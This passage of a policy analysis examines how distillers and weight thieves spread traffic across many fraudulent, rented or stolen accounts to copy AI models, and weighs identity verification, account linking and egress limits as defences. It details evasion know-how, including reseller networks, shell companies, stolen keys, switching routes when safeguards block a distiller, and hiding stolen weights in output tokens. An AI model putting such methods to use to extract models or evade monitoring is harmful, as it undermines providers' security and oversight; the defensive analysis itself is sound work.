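| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

In half of these cases, the average account had no more exchanges a day than a person might have in a chat window on a quiet day. Alibaba's 26 exchanges a day would also be normal for a programmer.

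A rate limit would barely restrict such light use. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, so 26 exchanges come to between 256,000 and 640,000 tokens. An account limited to 1,000 tokens a minute can receive more than twice the higher figure in a day. Anthropic could have applied that limit to all 25,000 accounts without slowing the average one.

The real accounts probably handled more exchanges a day than this average suggests, because Anthropic kept closing them. If about 3,500 were active at any one time, as on the busiest day, then 25,000 accounts over 45 days would have lasted about six days each. Each would have had about 180 exchanges a day while it was open, and the same throttle would have slowed them by a factor of 1.3 to 3, or 6 to 15 on the busiest day. Throttling therefore slows a distiller more when it is short of accounts, and closing accounts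 is one way to create that shortage.

Traffic on this scale would be dangerous if it were used to steal weights. If each of the 3 million exchanges on Alibaba's busiest day had returned 10,000 tokens, which is a high estimate, a thief hiding 3.75 bits in each token could, at that daily rate, get out a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold in four or five days. If the provider replayed answers and held the thief to 0.08 bits per token, the theft would take about seven months. Brown and colleagues' cap of 200,000 accounts is about ten times the size of any known network, but 3,500 busy accounts were enough to produce Alibaba's traffic.

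### Where the accounts came from

Distillers often rent access from resellers instead of opening accounts themselves. The reseller creates the accounts, usually under false identities and with fake or stolen payment cards, and replaces the ones that providers close. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

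Anthropic doesn't say whether these 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 in its February total. If most of them are, that total reflects the size of one reseller's business more than the number of accounts the three distillers needed. A reseller can also put many people behind one account. In a separate investigation into biological research, Anthropic found one account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

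Anthropic says one distiller, MiniMax, set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training.

SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A distiller that buys transcripts needs no accounts to collect answers, so the provider can throttle or identify only the people whose conversations were sold. They may be honest customers who don't know that a middleman kept a copy.

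In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list aggregators as a route to the models, along with resellers, cloud companies and the developers' own APIs. An aggregator is a service that gives customers access to many companies' models in one place. Some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so thousands of people may look to the developer like one large business customer. Shared premium subscriptions are another route, and they save the Chinese companies money.

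The agencies say the distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A single developer therefore sees only part of a campaign, so the agencies want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see. Zhipu moved between developers as well as routes. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards got in the way, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

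Other accounts are stolen from real customers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a trade in access at 70–90% below standard subscription prices. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of fraud, but his examples are specific. One software architect got a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before the fraud was contained.

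Thieves don't always need a password, because malicious software can copy an API key or the session token that keeps somebody logged in. Kirk's team examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A stolen key comes with its owner's payment history and rate limits, so the traffic appears to come from an established customer.

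Resellers also exploit free credits for new customers. One service with nearly 900 active users used the $100 credits that Amazon offers on its cloud platform. Start-ups can get up to $100,000 in credits from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. An attacker who splits traffic across accounts with free credit therefore also pays less for tokens.

### How investigators linked the accounts

A provider first has to work out which accounts belong together, and then who controls them. Shared details help with the first task. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests, and they also shared payment methods and worked in coordination. Independent reasons like these for grouping accounts let a provider combine weak evidence from each one.

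A provider can link accounts by their requests even if nothing in their registration connects them. Alibaba's system added the same fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Spreading requests across 25,000 accounts does not make such an instruction any harder to recognise. For the same reason, four prompts per user were enough to link the accounts in the campaign against OpenAI.

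Internet addresses can link accounts too. Kirk's team recorded over 105,000 attempts to sign up with an AI video company in one month, from only 251 internet addresses. That averages about 420 attempts per address, far more than a household or small office would make.

Anthropic linked accounts to companies using IP addresses, technical details of the requests and servers, and sometimes information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's public product plans.

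Shared resellers make this second task harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that links all the accounts in such a pool has found the reseller, but still has to work out which traffic came from which of the reseller's customers, some of whom may be ordinary people in China who want to use Claude. The provider needs to do this before accusing a particular company, though not before closing the whole pool.

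### The accused companies and the doubts

Freifeld reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the June letter. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly distilling American technology to build its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions about this before publication.

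In April 2026, a White House memo alleged that organisations based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of accounts to distil American models. China's embassy called the allegation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Some critics dispute how serious the conduct is rather than whether it happened. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and calls it a widely accepted technique in the industry. Kevin Wolf, who used to oversee US export rules, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API is not the same as exporting it. Neither point justifies using stolen payment cards or false identities, but companies can distil a model without them.

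The evidence for the accusations is mostly private. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but outsiders can't examine the account records or metadata behind them. OpenAI says people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it is unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and withheld further information "for security reasons". This is reasonable, since publishing the evidence would show attackers what to change, but it means readers have to trust the company's judgement.

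Twenty days before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic described Moonshot using much the same trick to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. This partly corroborates OpenAI's account, but the two companies share information about distillation, so OpenAI may not have reached its conclusion independently.

The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation, and name StepFun as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They say these six companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' AI development.

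Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

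The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in training. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, but these discrepancies are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of every detail.

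The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic sent its June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, and it has long supported limits on chip exports to China. These interests don't make its counts wrong, and inventing them would be risky because Alibaba could check its own records. But Anthropic chooses which campaigns to publish and what to count as a fraudulent account.

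How much the distillers gained is even harder to establish. If Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange is right, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. But Alibaba may have discarded much of this, and it also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Just Security points out that the benefit probably depends on the skill being copied, the new model's design and how well the company uses the data. Only the distiller could measure the benefit properly, by training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

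Nobody outside the providers can tell how many campaigns went unnoticed. The known distillers used the same payment cards, instructions or networks across accounts, and providers found them partly through these links. A distiller who avoided such mistakes would be missing from the record, so the published cases probably make account splitting look easier to detect than it is.

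## What does identity verification add, and where does it fail?

Identity verification is meant to show a provider who holds each account, so the provider can treat all of one customer's accounts as a group from the start, without waiting for distillers to reuse a payment card or a prompt. It works only to the extent that it stops one party from passing the check many times.

### From banks to AI companies

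Banks have to identify their customers so that criminals can't easily move money under false names. Jackson Wood of the trade-compliance company Descartes divides know-your-customer (KYC) checks into three parts. Customer identification means collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number. Due diligence means looking at what the customer does and where the money comes from. Enhanced due diligence means assessing the risk of money laundering, terrorist financing, fraud or theft.

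AI companies mostly ask for identification. Due diligence would mean comparing an account's traffic with the customer's stated business. For example, a dental practice that buys 7 million tokens of worked mathematics a day should have to explain why it needs them, even if its owner's passport is genuine.

The checks available to an AI company differ greatly in strength:

| Check | What it shows | How an attacker gets round it |
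|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read the mailbox | Creates more mailboxes |
| Phone number | Someone can receive a text message | Rents a number for one message |
| Payment card | A bank issued the card and it works | Uses prepaid, virtual or stolen cards |
| Government document and live face | Someone who matches the document took part | Forges both, or pays a real person |
| Company registration and ownership | The company exists, and certain people control it | Sets up a shell company with a stand-in owner |

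An email check costs an attacker almost nothing, since anyone who owns a domain can create as many addresses as they like. A phone check costs slightly more. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* describes services that rent out mobile numbers solely for opening accounts. These services have so many numbers that platforms can't keep up by blocking numbers linked to earlier abuse or to internet phone services.

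*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces a University of Cambridge index that tracks the daily cost of passing a text-message check on more than 500 platforms, using phone numbers from 197 countries. The researchers collected a year of data from four sellers and found that a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Passing the check cost an average of 8 cents on Facebook and Shopify, 10 cents on Instagram and 12 cents on Amazon, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

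Phone numbers cost more in countries with expensive SIM cards and stricter rules for buying them. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists prices of about $3 in Australia and nearly $5 in Japan. But if a provider accepts numbers from every country, attackers can buy them where they are cheapest, so high prices elsewhere don't protect it.

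Requiring a payment card lets an AI company rely partly on the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The bank may know exactly who the cardholder is, but the AI company learns only that the card works. One person can also hold several cards.

An identity check that requires a physical document and a live face is much harder to repeat across many accounts. The customer photographs a passport or driver's licence, then takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. Someone who has bought a stolen picture of a passport still lacks the physical document and its owner's face.

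To verify a business, the provider can look up its registration number and ask for proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. The strictest checks also identify the "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control the business. Without that step, the provider knows that the company exists but may not know who is behind it.

### What a verified identity adds

The most direct benefit of identity verification is that a provider can apply one rate limit across all of a person's accounts. If ten accounts carry the same verified identity, they can be made to share a single allowance of 1,000 tokens a minute instead of each getting its own.

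When accounts share an identity, the provider also has an independent reason to pool evidence from them, even if each looks almost innocent on its own. The shared identity would reveal the whole group immediately if the attacker had used it for every account.

Identity verification also makes bans last longer. A banned customer who signed up with a rented phone number can return for a few cents, but one who used a passport has to find another person or document. An attacker who loses 1,000 accounts a day would spend $6,000 a month replacing them if each costs 20 cents, and $3 million if each costs $100.

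The remaining benefit of identity verification is deterrence. Rinberg and colleagues compare random audits of a model's answers to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could look into any cell but the inmates couldn't tell when he was looking. Each inmate had a reason to behave even though the guard couldn't watch everyone at once. Likewise, a provider can deter theft without catching every case if customers have lasting identities and the penalty for getting caught is severe enough.

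A simple calculation shows why identity matters here. If q is the chance of getting caught, G is what a successful theft is worth and L is what the thief loses when caught, the theft is a bad bet when:

q × L > (1 − q) × G

A thief who could gain $10 million and has a 10% chance of getting caught is deterred only if the loss from getting caught, L, exceeds $90 million. An anonymous thief would lose little more than an account, so no affordable number of audits would deter them, but a named person might face prison or lose their career. Better detection reduces the punishment needed. With a 90% chance of getting caught, L has to exceed only about $1.1 million.

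Rinberg and colleagues add that audits deter only a thief who can't predict them and can't take everything in one action.

Identity verification is less convincing as a deterrent against distillers. Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February 2026, and by its own count both companies collected far more answers that summer. Anthropic had identified them without verified accounts, so deterring them would have required a serious consequence, not better identification.

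### What an identity costs the attacker

At $0.20 per account, the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators would cost $5,000. At $100 each, they would cost $2.5 million. Both prices are illustrative. The lower one is close to the Cambridge prices for phone checks, but the index covers text-message codes only, and the $100 price for an account with a verified document is an assumption. The same two prices give these totals for other networks:

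| Accounts | At $0.20 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 273 (Zhipu's cleaning of reasoning) | $55 | $27,300 |
| 3,500 (Alibaba's busiest day) | $700 | $350,000 |
| 25,000 (Alibaba, April to June) | $5,000 | $2.5 million |
| 200,000 (Brown and colleagues' assumed maximum) | $40,000 | $20 million |

At $100 each, identities would add $2.5 million to the cost of Alibaba's campaign, which is 9–22% of its estimated token bill, or about 9 cents per exchange. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges between April and June would come to 288–720 billion tokens at the lengths that Lambert assumed for other Chinese distillers. If every token were billed at $40 per million, the output price used earlier, the total would be $11.5–28.8 million.

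But distillers often avoid paying full price for tokens by using stolen keys, free credits or shared subscriptions. If Alibaba's operators paid only a tenth of that bill, identities at $100 each would cost roughly one to two times as much as the tokens. Verification therefore raises an attacker's costs by the largest proportion when its tokens are cheap.

Identity verification hardly affects a distiller who needs only a small amount of data, because one account and one identity are enough. A wealthy attacker who wants the weights of a leading model would probably also be willing to pay $2.5 million.

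With an identity check in place, an account costs an attacker as much as the cheapest way past the check. If a forged document and a fake video cost $2 per attempt and 2% of attempts succeed, each account costs $100 on average. If better forgeries at the same price succeed 20% of the time, that falls to $10. And if people will sign up with their own passports for $30, even a perfect forgery detector can't push the price above $30.

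Buying in bulk may raise the price, since the supply of willing people is limited. Demand already affects prices in the market for phone numbers, and The Star reports that bot prices rise before national elections. A distiller who needs 25,000 passport holders in six weeks would probably pay more for the last thousand than for the first.

### What providers require

OpenAI announced document checks for organisations in April 2025. Singh (2025) reported that organisations would need to pass a check to use some of OpenAI's upcoming models, and that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to use the checks to block developers in certain countries and to tie each developer to one organisation.

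Some developers said later that year that unverified organisations could use GPT-5 but couldn't stream its answers, that is, receive the text while the model was still writing it. That restriction would annoy a company building a chatbot but would hardly slow a distiller, who can wait for the finished answer.

Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Under the old rule, one document could have verified about four organisations a year. The change would have made little difference to a campaign as short as Alibaba's, which used its 25,000 accounts within 45 days, but it makes it harder to stockpile verified accounts.

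OpenAI's current rules let it require verification for certain products, features and models, but don't name the models. Individuals need an original government document and sometimes a selfie. Businesses give their legal name, address and activities, along with a tax or registration number if asked, and OpenAI may check these against official records. A customer who isn't approved keeps their existing access, so a distiller who fails the check can't use the restricted models but can continue to copy the others.

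Anthropic began checking identities on Claude in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now describes checks on individuals and businesses for "a few use cases". Customers may have to verify themselves when they use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. The page doesn't name any models. An individual needs a physical document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must also give its name, address and registration number.

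These checks may not reach the customers who matter most for exfiltration. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the privacy policy behind them, which took effect on July 8, 2026, covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic's own instructions show that it does check some organisations. In February, it also said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

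Google also verifies the identity of some developers who use its Gemini API. In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a developer complained that every request was failing while the check was in progress. The account had also run out of prepaid credit, so the check may not have caused the failures.

Google also changed its API keys in 2026. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, explains that the old keys identified the project to bill but not the caller. The new ones belong to a "service account", an identity for a piece of software. From June 19, the Gemini API was due to reject old keys that had no restrictions on their use. These changes should make a leaked key easier to trace and contain, but they don't identify the person behind the software.

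Customers can also reach some models through cloud platforms, where they sign up with the cloud company instead of the model's developer. If a cloud company has weaker checks than the developer, attackers can sign up there.

### What US law requires

The most relevant American proposal covers infrastructure-as-a-service companies, which rent out computing power, storage and other basic resources. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring these companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers in October 2023 and added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

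In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that, according to Crowell & Moring (2024), would require cloud companies to set up customer identification programmes and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Security Magazine adds that the checks would extend to customers' beneficial owners, and that a company could apply for an exemption if it showed it had a programme to deter abuse.

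The proposal seems to have stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that March AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as not finalised. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a later article by an identity-verification company, still treats the final rule as pending. VOVE ID, which has an obvious interest in a broad reading, argues that the rule would reach beyond traditional cloud companies, but a company that sells only a model's answers doesn't rent out computers in the usual sense.

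A different Commerce rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips they know a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, including subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is there. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

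This closed a long-standing gap. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that Commerce had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its export rules. Data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. The rule doesn't require AI companies to check the people who buy a model's answers, but it could make it harder for distillers to rent the chips they need for training.

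Congress has focused on punishing distillers and advising their targets. The BLADE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from August 2026, would have the government list foreign organisations that illegally distil American models and impose export controls and financial sanctions on them, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). These penalties could supply the consequences that Anthropic's public accusations lacked. A bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

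The GUARD Act, which a committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, would require AI chatbot companies to verify users' ages (U.S. Congress, 2026). That might lead more companies to collect identity documents. But an age check doesn't necessarily help against account splitting, because a company can confirm that a user is an adult without learning whether they have 50 other accounts.

### How attackers get verified accounts

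Verification works best against people who mass-produce accounts with invented names. These attackers depend on cheap sign-ups, and a document check can make each account hundreds of times more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, which makes stolen document images harder to use. Criminals with good forgeries and convincing fake video may still get through, but the provider can investigate their failed attempts.

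Identity verification does much less against rented accounts. The person who signs up is real, the passport is genuine and the selfie matches. That person then gives the attacker an API key, and the attacker's program can use it without another identity check. The provider could ask for new selfies at random times, but the attacker could pay the same person to take them. A limit of one account per person still helps because an attacker who wants 25,000 accounts has to recruit 25,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

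An attacker who steals a verified account inherits the victim's verification. The name on the account then leads investigators to the wrong person, and verification may make accounts more attractive to steal. It does give the provider a reliable way to reach the owner, who can confirm that the traffic isn't theirs and cancel the key. Preventing theft requires better protection for keys and quick detection of unusual use, because verification at sign-up can't stop it.

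A shell company can be properly registered while hiding who owns it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a registration number won't necessarily reveal that a Chinese company owns the business. A check on beneficial owners might have exposed MiniMax's shell company, unless someone else was posing as the owner. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists of required business details don't include owners.

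One successful shell company can replace a very large number of personal accounts. GPT-6 Astra's highest standard rate limit, 40 million tokens a minute, allows 57.6 billion tokens a day. At Lambert's assumed lengths, all the accounts in Alibaba's campaign together used 30–75 billion on its busiest day. An attacker would need a long record of spending to reach that limit, and the account would be conspicuous. Still, a provider that asks individuals for passports but accepts a business's registration number without further checks is applying its stricter check to the accounts that can extract less.

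Identity checks also miss the users of honest businesses. A company that builds an app on an AI model may have a million users, but the provider has verified only the company. Aggregators and resellers add more layers between the provider and the user. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have addressed a similar problem in cloud computing by requiring foreign resellers to identify their own customers.

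An AI provider could ask each business customer to tag its requests with a persistent ID for each end user. The provider could then set a limit per user without learning anyone's name. This would work for an honest app with one dishonest user. But a reseller helping a distiller can invent 1,000 IDs for it, which recreates the Sybil attack among end users, where the provider has even less information to check.

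### Is KYC necessary?

The best argument for identity verification is Douceur's result that a provider needs a trusted authority to stop one party from passing as many. Checking passports and company registers lets the provider rely on such an authority.

Providers have linked and closed large networks of accounts without identity documents, and Rinberg and colleagues say that their detection scheme doesn't need customers' names. So know-your-customer (KYC) checks aren't necessary for detecting an attack or for grouping careless attackers' accounts. They matter most when an attacker has carefully avoided leaving other links between accounts, but such attackers are also the most likely to rent real people's identities.

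Every check in the table can be bypassed, so KYC can only make attacks more expensive. Most security measures work this way, which makes this a weaker objection to KYC than it sounds. A check that raises the price of an account from 20 cents to $100 would ruin a business that depends on cheap, disposable accounts, but would be a modest expense for a large company or a government. It would also burden honest customers, including through some loss of privacy.

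Per-customer limits only work if the provider can stop one party from counting as thousands of customers, and document checks are the strongest widely used way to do that. The provider needs to ensure that each person counts only once, which doesn't strictly require knowing their name. But it does need to know who owns a business with very high limits, because one false business identity can give an attacker more access than thousands of fake personal accounts.

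## Which defences work however many accounts the attacker has?

A provider has three kinds of defence that don't depend on how many accounts the attacker has. It can cap the total data that leaves its servers, find accounts that work together and treat them as one customer, or make each answer less useful to someone copying the model. A cap works best against weight theft, and making answers less useful works mainly against distillation.

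### A cap on everything that leaves

An egress limit caps the total data that can leave a set of servers, whoever receives it. If only 100 gigabytes can leave per day, a thief can't take more than that in a day, whether they have one account or 200,000. The limit still works if the thief controls every inference server, as long as they don't also control the equipment that enforces it.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such limits in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) Most secrets, such as emails, are small, but a model's weights are enormous. Greenblatt argued that a company's best model might not write much more text over its whole life than the size of its own weights:

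- Under a well-known rule for training language models, called Chinchilla scaling, a model gets about 20 tokens of training text per weight.
- A company's best model is unlikely to write more than 10 to 100 times as much text as it saw in training, and may write less. With heavier use than that, it would pay the company to train a better model.
- Much of the text that a model processes comes from customers, and the provider doesn't need to send it back out.

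This leaves a range from less than one token per weight to about 2,000, and Greenblatt calls the ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal. The proposal also applies only to a company's best model, since companies often generate far more text with smaller ones.

The provider can improve the ratio by compressing its answers:

1. An outer data centre deals with customers and passes each request to an inner one, which holds the weights.
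2. The strong model in the inner data centre writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one.
4. Only the compressed answer crosses the limit. The outer data centre has its own copy of the weaker model and uses it to restore the text.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, gives likely tokens short codes. A token to which the weaker model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 50% and 0.015 bits if p is 99%. The provider has to pick a weaker model that it could accept losing, because a thief might steal the copy in the outer data centre.

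For example, Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. If each token took 0.1 bits, the books would fit into 10 terabytes. A thief who replaced every book with stolen data would have only a tenth of the weights.

The figure of 0.1 bits was optimistic. In a small experiment for the same article, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed to require further measures. Greenblatt gave the scheme a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful layer of defence.

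The thief also can't use all of the permitted output without ruining customers' answers or inventing a vast amount of fake traffic. The provider can make the stolen pieces harder to assemble by regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. This doesn't change the model's answers, but pieces taken before and after a shuffle don't fit together unless the thief undoes it. None of this stops an intruder from using the model inside the data centre.

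### How much time a cap buys

Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025. But a provider can't set the limit below what its customers need, and a popular service sends out a lot of text. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI outputs about one terabyte a day and that a leading model is about one terabyte in size. If so, a limit alone would delay a thief by about a day.

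The estimate of OpenAI's output contains a conversion error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converts them to 500 gigabytes at two bytes each. The correct figure is two terabytes, which would raise the estimate for OpenAI from one terabyte a day to four. The estimate also assumes that half of the tokens are output. A commenter on the article thought 10% was more plausible, which would lower the corrected estimate to 0.8 terabytes a day.

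One reply to the objection is that no single data centre sends out all of a company's text. If ten data centres each send 100 gigabytes a day, each can have its own limit of that size, and a thief who has broken into one needs ten days to take a terabyte of weights. A thief with servers in all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a day, so separate limits help only if the break-in is confined to a few sites.

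Traffic has also grown. The same commenter estimated in early 2026 that a large provider sends out 1–10 terabytes of text per data centre per day, and that leading models take up 1–10 terabytes. On these estimates, a thief with full use of one data centre's allowance would need between 2.4 hours and 10 days to copy out a model.

Another commenter asked whether people would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for a whole day. They surely would, and the reply was that these times are worst cases. A thief who can take over only 10% of the traffic unnoticed needs ten times as long. But the limit has to allow for busy periods, and the thief can also use that spare capacity.

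A provider that compresses customers' text can set a lower limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much lower the limit could be. They compressed real chatbot conversations using an open model with 7 billion weights, then repeated this with small add-ons trained on particular subjects, such as computer code. They also had a model rewrite its solutions to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible before compressing them.

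The table gives their rounded times for a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of uncompressed text a day. The last column assumes that the thief compresses the weights 16-fold.

| What crosses the limit | Size compared with the full text | Time to take the weights | With compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Compressed text | 18% | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| Compressed text, with subject add-ons | 9–10% | 10 days | 15 hours |
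| Short rewrites, compressed | 3–4% | 20 days | 30 hours |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days | 16 days |

The third row is the best result that keeps the text exactly as the model wrote it. It is roughly 1.4 bits per token, 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. At that rate, the 8 billion books would take up about 140 terabytes, more than the weights of the imagined GPT-6.

The last row is hypothetical. In it, a small model (Claude Haiku) drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model (Claude Opus) answers the questions, and the small model revises its draft. Only those ten one-bit answers pass through the limit. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, the revised answer was right 23–72% of the time on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

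Much of that improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school word problems, Haiku fixed 23% of its mistakes when Opus answered the questions and 19% when Haiku answered them itself. Opus was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have with a real customer.

Even ordinary compression works only if both data centres compute exactly the same probabilities, and the rounding differences that complicate replay checks can make an answer impossible to decode.

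An egress limit does little to protect small secrets. For example, if a company runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte add-on and sends out a gigabyte a day, a thief could take the add-on in 2.4 hours. A limit is more useful for protecting the full weights of a large model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues see its purpose as slowing a fast theft to an intermediate speed, so that monitoring has time to work.

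### Why a cap hardly affects distillation

The answers a distiller collects are ordinary traffic, which the limit has to let through. On the busiest day of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the accounts received perhaps 30–75 billion tokens. At two bytes each, that is 60–150 gigabytes, or 6–15% of the output of a service that sends out a terabyte a day. Only a very tight limit would constrain a campaign of this size, and it would constrain every honest customer too. By comparison, the 78 agent sessions that improved GLM-4.5 total less than 7 megabytes.

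The yes-or-no scheme would be an exception, because the small model writes the text that customers receive. A distiller would learn less from that text, but honest customers would also get it, despite paying for the large model.

### One limit for a group of accounts

A provider can set a single limit for a whole group of accounts by linking them through the kinds of evidence that exposed the known networks, such as shared payment cards, coordinated timing and repeated instructions. Suppose it links 3,500 accounts, each limited to 1,000 tokens a minute. Under those individual limits, the group can receive a total of 5 billion tokens a day. If the accounts share one allowance of 1,000 tokens a minute, the total falls to 1.44 million a day, and adding another account to the group gains the attacker nothing.

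The attacker still benefits from every account that the provider fails to link. If the provider finds 90% of the 3,500 accounts, the other 350 can still receive about 500 million tokens a day, about a tenth of the original total. The attacker can then open more accounts and avoid whatever exposed the others.

Linking accounts too readily is also dangerous. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare. If one unrelated pair in a million looks linked by chance, the provider gets 500,000 false links, an average of one per account because each link joins two accounts. Links also form chains. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an internet address with C, all three end up in one group. In a random network, a single giant group starts to form once members average more than one link each, so the provider could end up treating a large share of its customers as one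 attacker.

Requiring two kinds of link between accounts makes false links much less likely. If a second, unrelated kind of match occurs by chance in one pair in a thousand, requiring it cuts about 500,000 false links to about 500. Rare features should also count for more than common ones. For example, 100 accounts paying with one card are more suspicious than thousands of students using a university's internet address.

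For a large group, a joint limit is no milder than a ban. An honest customer in the group of 3,500 would get about 17 tokens an hour. The provider would need to let such customers leave the group by showing that the attacker doesn't control their account. This is a much narrower use of identity checks than asking every customer for a passport.

Accounts used to steal weights may be harder to link than accounts used for distillation, because they can send unrelated, ordinary questions. But a provider that replays answers can also pool the unexpected tokens from each server across all accounts, and opening more accounts doesn't help the thief against that.

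### Sharing evidence between companies

Grouping accounts on one service isn't enough, because the resellers' networks, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", also spread their traffic across other companies' cloud platforms.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list detection and sharing between companies among three immediate steps in their September 2026 advisory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation that spring, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Anthropic also published its findings in September, partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns on their platforms.

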